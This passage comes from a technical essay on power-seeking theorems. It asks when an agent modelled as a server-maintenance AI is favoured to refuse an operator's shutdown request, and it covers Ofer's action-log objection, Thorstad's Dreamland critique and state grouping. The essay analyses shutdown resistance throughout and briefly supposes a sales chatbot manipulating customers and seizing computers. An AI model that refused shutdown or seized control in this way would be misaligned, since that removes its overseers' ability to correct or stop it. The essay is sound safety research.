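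A fixed γ also commits the agent to one time scale. Hutter prefers weights that fall more slowly, such as 1/(k(k+1)) for the reward at step k. The total weight from step k onwards is then 1/k, and half of it lies within the next k steps, so the agent looks about as far ahead as it has already run. Each weight is tied to a fixed step, so the agent has no reason to change its plan as time passes. In the software example, moving at step n is worth (1/n)(1−1/n) under these weights, which is highest at n = 2, so the agent moves almost at once.

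### Stopping the model after a fixed number of steps

One can also end the model after T steps and treat the final states as terminal, as in the 1,000-step contract. Corollary 6.14 then applies despite the hour counter, and refusing is again average-optimal in 4/5 of the reorderings that produce no tie. Whether Off includes the counter makes no difference, because only one version of Off exists at the end.

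This is the only substitute that preserves the theorem itself, but it ignores everything before the final state. The result also depends on which end states the modeller treats as different. If the state included a log of everything the server had done, there would be far more than four ways to finish in a running state, and perhaps more than one way to finish in Off.

The horizon has to end at a fixed date. If an agent always looks two steps ahead, the end of its horizon moves with it, and Hutter shows that such an agent may keep changing its plan. In his version of the waiting problem, a single payment grows slightly with each step of delay. At every step, the best two-step plan is to wait now and collect at the next step, so the agent never collects. Letting the horizon grow is not a safe fix, because a horizon that grows with the square of the time can also produce very poor policies,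 according to *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*.

### Adding up total reward

A modeller who cares about the whole run, not just its end, can add up the rewards of T steps without discounting. For the server with an hour counter and a single Off state, refusing is then better with probability 0.8 − 0.3/T. At T = 10 this is 77%, the same as for discounting with an effective horizon of ten steps.

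Total reward depends on how reward is counted after shutdown. If the agent keeps receiving the Off state's reward until step T, adding the same number to every reward doesn't change whether accepting or refusing shutdown is better. If counting stops at shutdown, it can. In that case, when rewards lie between 0 and 1, running longer never lowers the total, so refusing is always at least as good. After subtracting 1 from every reward, running longer never raises the total, so accepting is always at least as good. Both results follow from the sign of the rewards, whatever the environment's structure. Over an infinite run, the totals for accepting and refusing are usually both infinite, so this measure works only for tasks that end or whose rewards die out.

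The following probabilities are for the server with an hour counter and independent random rewards.

| Measure | Refusing is better if Off is a single state | Refusing is better if Off counts the hours | What the modeller must decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted reward, γ = 0.9 | 77% | More than 99.9% | γ and the length of a step |
| Total reward over 10 steps | 77% | About 99% | The number of steps and what Off earns |
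| Reward of the state after T steps | 80% | 80% | T and which end states differ |
| Average over an infinite run | 80% | 100% | What to do if the average does not settle |

All four measures favour refusing, but for different reasons. In the third row, the agent has four running end states against one, which is the kind of count the theorem uses. In the other rows, the agent gains because it can choose again every hour. That gain depends on how rewards vary from hour to hour, so it would shrink if all four configurations usually did well or badly together.

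### One run and the average over many

So far we have assumed that the server runs for as long as the agent wants. Real servers fail, and the average reward across many agents can then differ from the average that one agent earns over time. Baumann and colleagues illustrate this with a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but leads through a crowd, where somebody destroys the robot on 1% of trips. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route earns about 89 points per trip on average, and the safe route earns 80. But a robot that always takes the direct route will almost certainly be destroyed eventually, and it earns nothing afterwards.

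Before that happens, it completes 99 deliveries on average and collects about 8,900 points. A robot on the safe route passes that total on its 112th trip, so the better choice depends on the horizon. If each trip's points count at its end, a discounting agent should prefer the safe route once its effective horizon exceeds about 1,240 steps.

A reward process is ergodic if the average over many runs at one moment equals the average along a single run over time. Baumann and colleagues prove that in a finite model with a fixed policy, the two averages agree in the long run if there is only one group of recurrent states and the run does not cycle through it with a fixed period. Textbooks often assume more. For example, *A Course in Dynamic Optimization* (Light, 2024) assumes that under every policy the agent can get from any state to any other, so it revisits each state infinitely often and the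 average does not depend on where it starts. A permanent Off state violates this assumption because the agent cannot leave it. Hutter makes the same point about the real world, where someone who loses an arm does not get it back.

Possible shutdown can also make average reward useless for comparing responses to the stop request. Suppose the running server has a 1% chance per hour of failing for good, which puts it in the single Off state. Every run then ends in Off, so the long-run average is the reward of Off whether the agent accepts or refuses. The two choices therefore tie for every reward function, even though the average over runs and the average along one run agree in the end. With discounting they do not tie, and the failure risk works like additional discounting, because a reward t steps later counts only if the server is still running, with probability 0.99^t. With random rewards,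 refusing is optimal with probability 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.99γ, which approaches 79.7% as γ approaches 1.

If the risk falls quickly enough, the two averages differ permanently. *Average-Cost Optimality Results for Borel-Space Markov Decision Processes with Universally Measurable Policies* (2021) describes a chain that at each step either climbs to the next number or drops to zero and stays there. Zero is its only recurrent state. The chain can model a server that counts the hours it has run, with zero as Off, a permanent failure. Suppose the chance of failure is 1/4 in the first hour, 1/9 in the second, 1/16 in the third and so on. Exactly half of all runs then never fail. If running earns 1 per hour and Off earns 0, the average over many runs approaches 1/2, but each run's own long-run average is either 1 or 0. The RSD gives Off a share of 1/2 and gives the other half to no state, because the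 server never returns to an earlier hour.

The gap can arise without any shutdown. In Baumann and colleagues' coin-toss game, the gambler's wealth grows by 5% per toss on average, but one win and one loss together reduce it by 10%. Nearly every gambler who keeps staking everything ends up with almost nothing, and the average grows only because a few become enormously rich.

The relevant average depends on who bears the result. A company with 10,000 servers may care about the average over all of them, since the survivors can make up for the failures, but the owner of a single server has only one run. In the standard theory, discounted, total and average reward are all expected values, which are averages over runs, so choosing among them does not settle which average is relevant. Baumann and colleagues describe the explicit link between discounting and ergodicity in reinforcement learning as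 an open problem.

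## Checking what a full record of actions does to the count

When the model stops after a fixed number of steps, a record of past actions can greatly increase the number of end states to count. The commenter Ofer argued on LessWrong in 2021 that, with such a record, neither answer to a stop request leads to more end states than the other.

### Ofer's argument

Ofer starts from a world with very complex dynamics, where different actions leave different traces. The agent may therefore never reach the same state by two different sequences of actions, in which case the states form a tree whose paths split and never rejoin. If the agent also has the same number of actions in every state, and each leads to a different next state, the tree has constant branching, and the part beyond each action has the same shape. If each state's reward is also drawn independently from the same distribution, POWER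 is equal in every state, and no action is more likely to be optimal than another.

The last step extends this to simple environments. An action log is a part of the state that records every action the agent has chosen and affects nothing else. If the agent always has the same set of actions, adding an action log turns any model into a tree with constant branching.

Ofer thought it absurd that a harmless log could remove an AI system's reason to avoid shutdown, and took this as a sign that counting over all reward functions is the wrong way to express instrumental convergence. His example was a sales chatbot whose reward is the money a customer pays. A capable enough chatbot might manipulate the customer, seize computers and stop anyone from interfering, even in a world where no two sequences of messages lead to the same state.

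### The maintenance agent with a log

Suppose the maintenance agent chooses one of the four configurations in each of the three hours after it answers the stop request. The model ends there, and the final state lasts forever. Without a log, the five end states are the four configurations and Off, so refusing the request is average-optimal in 4/5 of the reorderings, as before.

With a log of commands, an agent that refuses can produce 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 different records, so it has 64 possible end states. The number of end states after accepting depends on how the log works. If the agent keeps issuing commands after the shutdown and the log keeps recording them, even though the server no longer responds, accepting also leads to 64 possible end states. If all 128 end states have different rewards, the one with the highest reward follows refusal in exactly half of the reorderings.

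| What the state records | End states after refusing | End states after accepting | Share of reorderings that favour refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current configuration only | 4 | 1 | 4/5 |
| Every command until shutdown | 64 | 1 | 64/65 |
| Every command, even after shutdown | 64 | 64 | 1/2 |
| Every command, with a fifth one available after shutdown | 64 | 125 | 64/189, or about 34% |

POWER changes in the same way. With random rewards between 0 and 1, the log that never stops raises the agent's POWER after accepting from 1/2 to 64/65. The agent gains only a choice between 64 records of commands that did nothing, but a reward function drawn at random over the end states gives those records as much weight as anything that happens to the server.

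If the log includes a fifth command after shutdown, accepting shutdown becomes the favoured option. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, uses a similar construction to object to the theorems. He replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. The states could stand for internal processes such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it. A defender can accept this, in which case designers could remove the danger by telling agents about Dreamland. Alternatively, the defender can reply that a sophisticated agent would value all of Dreamland's states about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy for that reply, but points out that it gives up the way of counting that made shutdown look unlikely.

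### Why the two answers tie

The tie follows from swapping the two halves of the tree. Each state after refusing pairs with the state after accepting whose log is otherwise the same, so "refused, then 2, 4, 1" pairs with "accepted, then 2, 4, 1". Including the states along the way, each half has 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 states, which gives 85 pairs.

For any reward function R, let R′ be R with the two rewards in every pair swapped. Each hour, a sequence of commands after accepting earns the same reward under R′ as the same sequence after refusing earns under R. Refusing is therefore strictly better under R exactly when accepting is strictly better under R′. Swapping again restores R, so each reordering that favours refusing has exactly one partner that favours accepting.

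Turner and colleagues derive their results from the same kind of symmetry. Without a log, only the refusing side contains a copy of the other, but when a log never stops, each side contains a copy of the other. The paired sequences match at every step, so the tie holds at every discount rate, not just in the farsighted limit.

The same reasoning shows that POWER is equal throughout a tree that goes on forever. Let X be the total discounted reward of the best plan from some state, including that state's own reward R. Each of the four next states begins a tree of the same shape, with rewards from the same distribution. Their best totals, X₁ to X₄, are therefore independent of each other and distributed like X:

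X = R + γ · max(X₁, X₂, X₃, X₄)

POWER = (1−γ) × average of max(X₁, X₂, X₃, X₄)

The second line is the same for every state in the tree. Turner accepted this part of the argument.

### A tree without constant branching

The proof requires constant branching, which non-repeating states do not guarantee. If the log stops at shutdown, the paths still never rejoin, but 64 of them follow refusing and only one follows accepting. Refusing then wins in at least 64/65 of the reorderings, more than in the model without a log. A record of the past can therefore either strengthen the result or remove it, depending on whether the agent's choices still affect the state after shutdown.

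Chess is a practical example of the effect of uneven branching. Beal and Smith had chess programs evaluate positions with random numbers, which carry no information about who is winning. Programs that searched more moves ahead still beat those that searched fewer. A move that leaves many further moves open is more likely to lead to the best random number, so deeper searches favoured mobile pieces, which is good strategy in chess. If every move left the same number of continuations, the search would not produce this preference.

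Ofer agreed that where an agent can lose its influence over the environment, the tree never has constant branching, and POWER should generally correlate with keeping that influence. He thought many real problems are like this, though not all. He said the answer for the sales chatbot depends on whether the state includes messages the chatbot sends after the customer has closed the browser window. If it does, POWER is the same everywhere.

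Turner agreed but didn't see this as a problem. He argued that if the chatbot can always add another message, whatever happens in the world, it has no influence to gain or lose. The model is then equivalent to an agent writing strings into numbered slots, one after another, and nobody would expect most reward functions over the slots to favour particular strings. Ofer replied that he meant a state that records the location of every atom in an Earth-like world, and a reward for payments. Such a chatbot could still have good reason to take control, because staff at a bank it had hacked might shut the scheme down. Both claims can be true, because Turner was considering all reward functions and Ofer was describing only one.

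### Reward functions that ignore the log

Turner's first reply was that the log changes which reward functions are counted, but not what is optimal for any of the old ones. Suppose the agent's reward depends only on the server's final state, which is either off or one of four configurations. Of the 64 histories that follow refusing, 16 end in each configuration, and all 64 that follow accepting end with the server off. The agent still has five outcomes to choose from, and refusing is optimal in 4/5 of the ways to assign five different rewards to them, as it was without the log.

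The swap of the two halves no longer applies to these reward functions. For example, one of them gives a reward of 1 for ending in configuration 2 and 0 for everything else. Its swapped partner gives a reward of 1 if the agent accepts the shutdown and its last ineffective command was "configuration 2". The partner's reward depends on what the log contains, so the partner falls outside the set we are counting.

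If every reward is 0 or 1, there are 2^128 (about 3.4 × 10^38) reward functions on the 128 end states, and only 32 of them depend on the five results alone. A count over all of them is in effect a count of reward functions that depend on the log. Adding a log to a real server would therefore not make an agent more willing to shut down, and an agent with one of the 32 would behave exactly as before.

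Thorstad objects to reorderings more generally, because an agent pursues the values it has and not rearrangements of them. He suggests they are most naturally read to mean that a slightly different design or training environment could easily have produced one of the rearranged versions. On that reading, the 1/2 matters only if designers could easily have ended up with an agent that cares which commands it issues to a dead server.

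### Rewards over whole histories

Turner's second reply was that rewards over action histories are expressive enough to make any behaviour optimal. To get an agent to issue the commands 2, 4 and 1, one can simply reward it when the log contains those commands in that order. Rewards that depend only on the state of the world make this much harder. Turner challenged Ofer to write a state-based reward function for Pac-Man under which an optimal player with a discount rate near 1 starts by circling the level counterclockwise. Such functions provably exist, but he thought they were hard to specify.

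Later in 2021, Turner turned this into a general result about utility functions over action-observation histories, which assign a value to everything an agent does and sees, in order. In one example, the agent looks at a 2 × 2 black-and-white image and flips one pixel per step for 50 steps. If it flips the first pixel in the first step, it "dies", and its later actions no longer affect the image. But those actions still belong to the history, so each first action leads to 4^49 histories, or about 3 × 10^29. The swap shows that as many reorderings favour dying as favour surviving. Turner concluded that optimal behaviour for such utility functions tends to look like random twitching. His proof is for deterministic environments with a fixed end. He expected no interesting convergence in stochastic environments either, but said that the use of the theorems there depends on the details.

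The result holds only for histories that include actions. Without them, the count is lopsided again, because the dead agent in this example can see only one sequence of images.

Rohin Shah, a co-author of the original paper, had made a related point in 2018 in response to an argument by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky about coherence, the requirement that an agent's choices be consistent. An agent that prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples will pay for each exchange and end up with the fruit it started with. Yudkowsky argued that a sufficiently capable agent would not make visible mistakes of this kind, so it would look to us as though it maximised the expected value of some utility function.

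Shah answered that every agent maximises some utility function over histories. For any policy, we can define a utility function that gives 1 at each step where the agent does what the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise, so the policy earns the maximum at every step. By this standard, a robot that only twitches maximises expected utility, and so does an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with the letter A. We therefore cannot infer that an agent will acquire resources or resist shutdown just because it maximises some utility function over histories.

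One commenter objected that a twitching robot might seek resources so that it could keep twitching. Shah replied that this would be true of an agent built to maximise twitching, but not of motors connected to a random number generator. The maintenance agent illustrates the difference. If it earns a point for every hour in which the log records the command "configuration 2", it will refuse a shutdown that ends the log but be indifferent to one that lets the log continue.

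*Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) connects Shah's point to recurrence. Suppose a traveller pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, another $50 to go on to Berkeley, and a third $50 to return to San Francisco. This looks inconsistent only if the traveller has returned to the same state. But they are now older, perhaps sunburned, and remember the trip, so each choice was between new states and the three payments are consistent. AI Impacts makes a similar point about an airline passenger who flies in a circle and ends up with less money, but isn't worried about having been exploited. The argument from circular trading and the theorem about recurrent states both need a return to an earlier state, and an observer can find one only by ignoring some differences between states.

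The 2019 post also makes it harder to dismiss rewards over histories as artificial. It gives the example of someone who wants to write a book that at least one person will read every year for a thousand years. There may be no single snapshot of the world that shows whether this has succeeded. A maintenance agent might likewise be told never to restart the server twice in one day. Such goals depend on the past, but not on commands that had no effect. The restart rule distinguishes between some of the 64 histories in which the server runs, but it treats all 64 logs of a dead server alike. It therefore doesn't support an even count, which requires a reward that depends on what the agent commands after it has lost all influence.

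### Can the world record a switched-off agent's choices?

Ofer said that if the agent controls a robot in a room with a security camera, the recorded video has the same effect as a log. Turner's third reply was that Ofer's log is physically impossible, because it records the agent's choices even after an explosion has destroyed the agent. Once the robot is destroyed, it can't do anything for the camera to film, so the usual reasons for avoiding destruction apply.

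Ofer answered that instead of destroying the agent, one could shut its robot in a box, where it could still move but not affect anything outside. If the box is small compared with the rest of the world, this is practically the same as being dead. He added that his argument only requires that one could work out the agent's complete action history from any state it can reach, so it doesn't need a separate log. He pointed out that any deterministic environment with reversible dynamics meets this condition, except where several actions have the same effect.

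The exception for actions with the same effect matters a great deal here. Reversible dynamics prevent different states from merging, but they do not make two commands lead to different states when no machine is running to carry them out. If an operator ends the maintenance agent's process, its later "commands" exist only in the model, and there is one history after accepting, with or without the camera.

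The box is a better example, and it has a close equivalent in software. An operator can revoke access to the server but leave the agent's process running. The agent then keeps choosing commands and writing them to its own memory, which does give 64 end states on each side. The count therefore depends on what exactly a stop request shuts off. Even with access revoked, the tie appears only if the reward function distinguishes between the useless commands. For rewards that depend only on the server, refusing still wins in 4/5 of the reorderings.

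Turner later conceded part of the point about reversible dynamics. He said that when the dynamics are reversible and the agent observes the full state, each action history leads to a unique state of the world, which is basically the case where he had found no convergence. He added that without full observation, reversibility is not enough to eliminate convergence.

### Simple reward functions

In the end, neither Ofer nor Turner wanted to count all reward functions equally. Ofer proposed weighting each one by how likely we are to meet an AI system that pursues it, which he expected to favour reward functions with short descriptions. Turner agreed that the goals people might give an agent are highly structured, and said he would still expect instrumental convergence for them in practice. But he held that Ofer had to show in what sense instrumental convergence exists in the model with a log,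 and he doubted that simplicity alone would show this, since many simple reward functions refer to actions.

Ofer replied that these are few compared with all the reward functions that depend on the action history. Specifying a typical function that assigns a reward of 0 or 1 to each of the 128 end states takes 128 bits, while specifying one that depends only on the server's five results takes five bits once we have listed those results.

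The simple reward functions that do refer to the log need not change the result much. "Reward accepting and then commanding 2, 4, 1" has a partner of the same length that rewards refusing and then commanding 2, 4, 1. If all of them come in such pairs, they split evenly between accepting and refusing. Suppose a fraction q of the weight goes to reward functions that ignore the log and favour refusing in 4/5 of cases, and the rest goes to reward functions that split evenly. Refusing is then optimal with probability 0.8q + 0.5(1−q), or 0.5 + 0.3q. At q = 0.9 this is 77%, and at q = 0.1 it is 53%. Nobody in the exchange estimated q, and it can't be derived from the theorems.

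A simplicity weighting also undermines the count where nobody disputes the log. With the log that stops at shutdown, every reward function that favours accepting has 64 partners that favour refusing. Shah at first suggested that a similar ratio would hold under this weighting, because each partner is only slightly more complex than the original. Ofer objected that one must specify which partner is meant. Picking one out of 64 takes 6 bits, and each extra bit halves the weight, so each partner gets 1/64 of the original's weight, and all 64 together weigh no more than the original. The description must also include enough of the environment to find the partners, which takes further bits. Shah withdrew the claim.

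The pairing argument then no longer guarantees that reward functions favoring refusal carry even half of the weight. Simple reward functions may still favor refusing far more often, since "keep the website fast" and "use little electricity while serving customers" both require a running server. But showing this requires examining the simple reward functions themselves.

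## Grouping end results into outcome classes

A clock or an action log splits one result into many states that most objectives would value equally. In the server with an hour counter, configuration 2 in hour 50 and configuration 2 in hour 51 are different states, but someone who wants a fast website has no reason to prefer one over the other. An outcome class is a set of such states, or of histories, that count as one result because the reward functions under consideration assign them the same reward. Turner and Tadepalli state their general result for sets of outcomes, so the counting argument works for classes as well as for cycles.

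### Conditions for a sound grouping

A class can take the place of a 1-cycle in the count if it meets three conditions:

1. Every reward function under consideration gives all states in the class the same reward.
2. The agent can bring the class about with certainty.
3. The class can last as long as the agent's horizon.

"Configuration 2, at any hour" meets all three conditions. The agent can get there in two steps and then choose configuration 2 again every hour. Staying in a class earns the same reward each hour, and switching between classes never earns a higher average than staying in the best one. So with finitely many classes, some policy always achieves the highest average reward, even though no state recurs. The server with an hour counter again has four classes after refusing and one after accepting, so refusing is average-optimal in 4/5 of the reorderings.

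The first condition limits which reward functions one may count. If it allowed all of them, then for any two states, some reward function would give them different rewards. Each state would then be its own class, and if states included an hour counter, no class would last longer than an hour. Choosing a grouping therefore means choosing a set of reward functions, and the resulting fraction holds only for that set.

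The set of reward functions must also be large enough to allow the proof's swaps. Suppose the four configurations handle 100, 200, 300 and 400 requests an hour, Off handles none, and the reward is the number of requests times a weight that may be positive or negative. These five classes meet all three conditions. But configuration 4 is always best when the weight is positive, and Off is always best when it is negative. No choice of weight swaps the rewards of Off and configuration 1 while leaving the others unchanged, so the fraction 4/5 has no meaning for this set.

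Whether a class lasts long enough to treat as permanent depends on the discount rate. Suppose operators restart the server a week after each shutdown and give the agent back its choice of configuration. At γ = 0.9 per hour, only about 2×10^−8 of the total weight falls after the restart, so the agent can treat Off as permanent. At γ = 0.9999, about 98% of the weight falls after the restart, so Off is only a delay. In the farsighted limit, as γ approaches 1, accepting shutdown and refusing it are equally good.

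### State aggregation and bisimulation

In reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards, researchers have long grouped states to make planning cheaper. The strictest standard for such a grouping is bisimulation. Two states s and s′ are bisimilar if they have the same reward and if, for every action a and every class C,

P(next state is in C | s, a) = P(next state is in C | s′, a).

*Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) gives the example of a dishwashing robot, for which new kitchen wallpaper is irrelevant. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) traces the idea of merging states to John Kemeny and Laurie Snell's 1960 work on lumpability. A Markov chain is lumpable if merging some of its states produces another Markov chain.

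The hour counter passes this test if rewards don't depend on the hour. From configuration 2, each action leads to the same next configuration in hour 50 as in hour 51. Merging the hours gives back the original six-state server, and the theorem applies to that smaller model unchanged.

Bisimulation is usually defined for one reward function, but counting requires a grouping that works for every reward function in the set. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes bisimulation as too restrictive for learning, partly because it accounts for policies the agent may never select. This strictness is useful for counting because different reward functions make different policies optimal.

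Hutter's *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (2014) shows that working with a single reward function can allow more states to be merged than bisimulation does. In one example, four raw states violate the bisimulation condition but form two pairs with equal values within each pair, so merging each pair preserves the values exactly. Such a merger is risky when counting across reward functions, because two states with equal values under one reward function may have different values under another.

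In the farsighted limit, a grouping can also be looser than bisimulation. Suppose leaving configuration 2 takes an extra hour after hour 1,000. States before and after that hour are no longer bisimilar, because the same action has different immediate effects. But the agent can still reach and hold the same five results, so the fraction remains 4/5. With a fixed γ below 1, the delay could change the agent's choice.

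Real states rarely match exactly. *Methods for computing state similarity in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) points out that slight numerical differences can produce a completely different grouping. Thomas Dean and Robert Givan therefore let states share a cluster if their rewards and transition probabilities differ by at most a small ε, according to *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022). *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2017) bounds how much reward an agent loses if it plans in the smaller, clustered model and acts in the full one.

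Hutter shows that if deviating once from the optimal policy reduces total discounted reward by at most ε, deviating at every step reduces it by at most ε/(1−γ). With ε = 0.01, γ = 0.99, and rewards between 0 and 1, the loss is at most 1 out of a possible total of 100.

A small loss of reward does not guarantee the same answer to the stop request. If accepting and refusing are worth almost the same, a tiny error can reverse the choice with almost no loss of reward. The count depends on how many reward functions produce such near-ties, which cannot be determined from bounds on lost reward.

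### How the grouping changes the fraction

Suppose refusing gives the agent m classes to choose from and accepting gives it k. If all the classes have different rewards, each has the highest reward in the same number of reorderings. Refusing is therefore average-optimal in m/(m+k) of the reorderings.

If the reward functions distinguish only "running" from "off", m and k are both 1 and refusing gets 1/2. Separating the four configurations raises this to 4/5, even though the server and the agent's actions are the same.

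Turner and colleagues argue that we should expect symmetry between groups of results because structured environments tend to split into factors, which are properties that combine freely. For example, if a robot can move between three similar rooms, its location consists of a room number and a position in the room. Its RSDs fall into three matching groups, and changing the room number turns one group into another.

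Factors also show which extra details affect the fraction. Suppose the agent can choose among three backup schedules as well as four configurations. If backups stop at shutdown, there are twelve results after refusing shutdown and one after accepting it, so the fraction for refusing is 12/13. If another machine continues the backups and the agent can set the schedule before shutting down, there are twelve results after refusing and three after accepting, so the fraction is 4/5 again. A factor cancels out if it has the same number of values on both sides and the agent can choose among them in both cases.

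Accepting can also offer more choice than refusing. Suppose that before shutting down, the agent can hand the website to one of ten backup systems, each with different lasting effects. If the reward functions distinguish these ten aftermaths, refusing is average-optimal in only 4/14 of the reorderings by direct counting, or about 29%, and accepting in the other 10/14. Turner and Tadepalli's rule guarantees that accepting is average-optimal in at least 2/3 of the reorderings, because the four results after refusing fit twice into the ten after accepting.

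The Pac-Man example in the original paper has many end results too. Its game-over screen shows the final configuration of the board, so different deaths lead to different terminal states. A player who walks into the ghost now reaches only one of them, while a player who survives can still reach thousands of end results, including later deaths. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghost, but this doesn't show that most optimal players stay alive in the end. If the reward functions treat all game-over screens as one class, a surviving player can still reach that class later, so avoiding the ghost is average-optimal for every reward function, including those that favour death.

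### When chance selects the aftermath

The 4/14 figure holds only if the agent chooses the backup system. If the operators instead draw one of the ten at random, accepting gives the agent a single probability distribution over the ten aftermaths. The agent can no longer choose the best one, so the aftermaths fail the second condition.

Let all fourteen rewards be independent random numbers between 0 and 1, and let M be the average of the ten aftermaths. Accepting is optimal when all four configurations have rewards below M, which has probability M⁴ once M is known. M has a mean of 1/2 and a variance of 1/120, so

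average of M⁴ = (1/2)⁴ + 6 · (1/2)² · (1/120) + 0.0002 = 0.0752.

The last term is M's fourth central moment, and M's third central moment is zero. Accepting is therefore optimal about 7.5% of the time, compared with 20% for a single Off state and 71% when the agent can choose the aftermath. The probability is low because averaging pulls the lottery's value towards 1/2, while the best of the four configurations averages 4/5. As the number of aftermaths grows, the probability that accepting is optimal falls towards 1/16.

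| How the modeller describes the results | Choices after refusing | Choices after accepting | Refusing is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running or off | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Four configurations or off | 4 | 1 | 4/5 |
| Ten aftermaths, which the agent chooses | 4 | 10 | 4/14, or about 29% |
| Ten aftermaths, which chance selects | 4 | 1 lottery | About 92.5%, for uniform random rewards |

The last row depends on the distribution of rewards in a way that the others do not. If one of the fourteen results has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0, accepting is optimal in ten of the fourteen distinct reorderings, because a one in ten chance of a reward is better than none. Predicting the answer therefore requires knowing how far the agent controls which result occurs, as well as how many results are possible.

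### Thorstad's Dreamland problem

Thorstad's Dreamland example tests the same dependence on grouping, but in it the agent controls everything. Dreamland is a closed network of harmless states that replaces shutdown, and the agent can move between any two of them in one step. Thorstad adds it to an environment from Turner and colleagues' paper, in which the agent can otherwise enter either of two rooms and most reward functions favour either room over an ordinary shutdown.

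In the server model, suppose accepting the stop request sends the agent into a Dreamland of n states, four of which can copy the four configurations move for move. The options tie when n = 4. Accepting is average-optimal in 5/9 of the reorderings when n = 5, and in 96% when n = 96. Because the copy matches at every step, most reward functions favour accepting at every discount rate, not just in the limit.

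Such a network would be easy to build. A 41-bit memory has more than two trillion possible contents, so if the agent could rewrite it freely at each step, Dreamland could match in number the trillions of things Turner imagined a surviving agent doing.

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), an earlier version of the argument, stresses that the theorems make few assumptions about how designers choose rewards, and that the count relies on modelling shutdown as a single state. Like the 2026 version, it also discusses whether the threat is durable, meaning that no easy technical fix would remove it.

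According to both versions, defenders of the theorem must either accept Dreamland as an easy fix or treat its states as alike and give up the count that made shutdown look unlikely. In the 2024 version, Thorstad adds that one must then examine how agents evaluate states, which makes most of Turner and colleagues' results unavailable.

A defender can accept that most reward functions favour Dreamland, as Turner does in *MDPs are not subjective* for a Pac-Man game with vast numbers of distinguishable game-over states, and still deny that telling agents about Dreamland would make them safe. The fix works only for agents that value some Dreamland states much more than others. An agent that wants a fast website has no reason to care which sheep it counts, and would still refuse. But a defender who argues this way also concedes that a count over all reward functions is a poor guide to the goals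 people give their agents.

The other reply is to make Dreamland a single outcome class, so that refusing gets 4/5 again. Thorstad is right that this abandons neutrality about goals, but he goes too far in claiming that it loses most of the results, because the theorem still applies to the grouped model. The defender needs evidence that the relevant goals treat the Dreamland states alike and the four configurations differently. Merging the Dreamland states without applying the same test to the configurations would decide the answer in advance. If the goals also treat the configurations alike, refusing gets only 1/2.

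Defenders can also let the outcomes in a class differ slightly in value. Suppose Dreamland has a random value between 0 and 1, and each of its states adds a bonus of at most 0.05. The best Dreamland state is then worth at most 0.05 more than the shared value, however many states there are. If the four configurations have independent random rewards as before, accepting is optimal at most 25% of the time, compared with 20% for a single Off state with no bonus. If all the Dreamland rewards were independent instead, accepting would be optimal nearly 100% of the time for a large enough Dreamland.

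The same reasoning weakens the case for refusing when the configurations resemble each other. Suppose running and being off each have an independent random value between 0 and 1, and each configuration and Off adds a random bonus between 0 and 0.1. Refusing is then optimal about 53% of the time, much closer to 1/2 than to 4/5. Adding near-copies of a result to either side has little effect because the number of states matters only to the extent that goals value them differently.

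### What could justify a grouping

One option is to group end results by the concepts the agent uses in planning. An agent compares results as it represents them, so if its plans contain only the item "server off", it cannot aim for one of ten aftermaths. This grouping can conflict with Turner's rule that the agent's inputs determine the states. On a natural reading, that rule would merge all ten aftermaths into a single Off state and give refusing a fraction of 4/5. But an agent can plan for events it will never observe, as people do when they write wills. If it has goals about which backup system takes over, and can choose one, the relevant fraction is 4/14.

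Planning concepts are also hard to identify from outside the agent. An agent that reads timestamps can tell one hour from the next without preferring either, so finding a distinction in its plans or internal representations doesn't show that its goals depend on that distinction. The concepts can also change. An agent that learns what the backup systems do may begin to distinguish aftermaths it used to treat as the same.

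A designer's specification is easier to inspect. If the reward depends only on response time and electricity use, two states with the same readings belong to the same class, even if their logs differ. But the specification usually also shows which class ranks highest. If it rewards uptime, we should expect the agent to refuse, and counting reorderings adds nothing. The count is more useful when the classes are known but their ranking is not, for example when many customers deploy the same agent with their own priorities for the same five results. Even then, 4/5 is a forecast only if each result is equally likely to be a customer's favourite. Knowing the classes does not establish this, nor does it answer Thorstad's separate objection that reorderings reveal little about an agent's actual motives.

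The remaining option is to see which grouping predicts behaviour. In the comments on *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, Adam Shimi worried that having to run agents to discover the model's structure would defeat the theory's purpose, which is to warn people before they build a dangerous system. Turner replied that the agent's inputs and outputs and the environment's dynamics are enough to determine the structure without running the agent. But he found it interesting that an agent's power-seeking tendencies are evidence about how it encodes its states.

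For the maintenance agent, one could compare many agents with varied goals before and after adding the ten selectable aftermaths. If refusals fall from about 80% to about 29%, the agents' goals probably distinguish the aftermaths. If refusals stay at 80%, the goals probably treat them as one class. The comparison requires separate runs, because an agent that accepts cannot return to try the other answer. Agents that learn a grouping for themselves face the same difficulty. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* describes work on choosing a state abstraction from a given library, but that work assumes there are no trap states, such as a permanent Off.

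The modeller must also fix the grouping before looking at the results. Every fraction strictly between 0 and 1 has the form m/(m+k) for some positive whole numbers m and k, so any observed refusal rate in that range fits some choice of classes. For example, a refusal rate of 60% fits three classes against two. That rate supports the grouping only if the same classes also predict what happens after a change to the server or to the agent's options.

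## Counting observation histories when the agent sees only part of the world

Outcome classes still require a list of states to group, and an agent that sees only part of its surroundings doesn't know which state it is in. In August 2021, Turner proposed a version of the theorems that counts observation histories instead of states. An observation history is the full sequence of what an agent observes up to a fixed end.

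### Beliefs seldom repeat

When states are hidden, an agent usually plans using a belief, which is a probability distribution over those states that it updates after every action and observation. The belief contains everything in the agent's past that helps predict its future, so a model whose states are beliefs is an MDP. But possible beliefs form a continuum, and the theorems about cycles need finitely many states.

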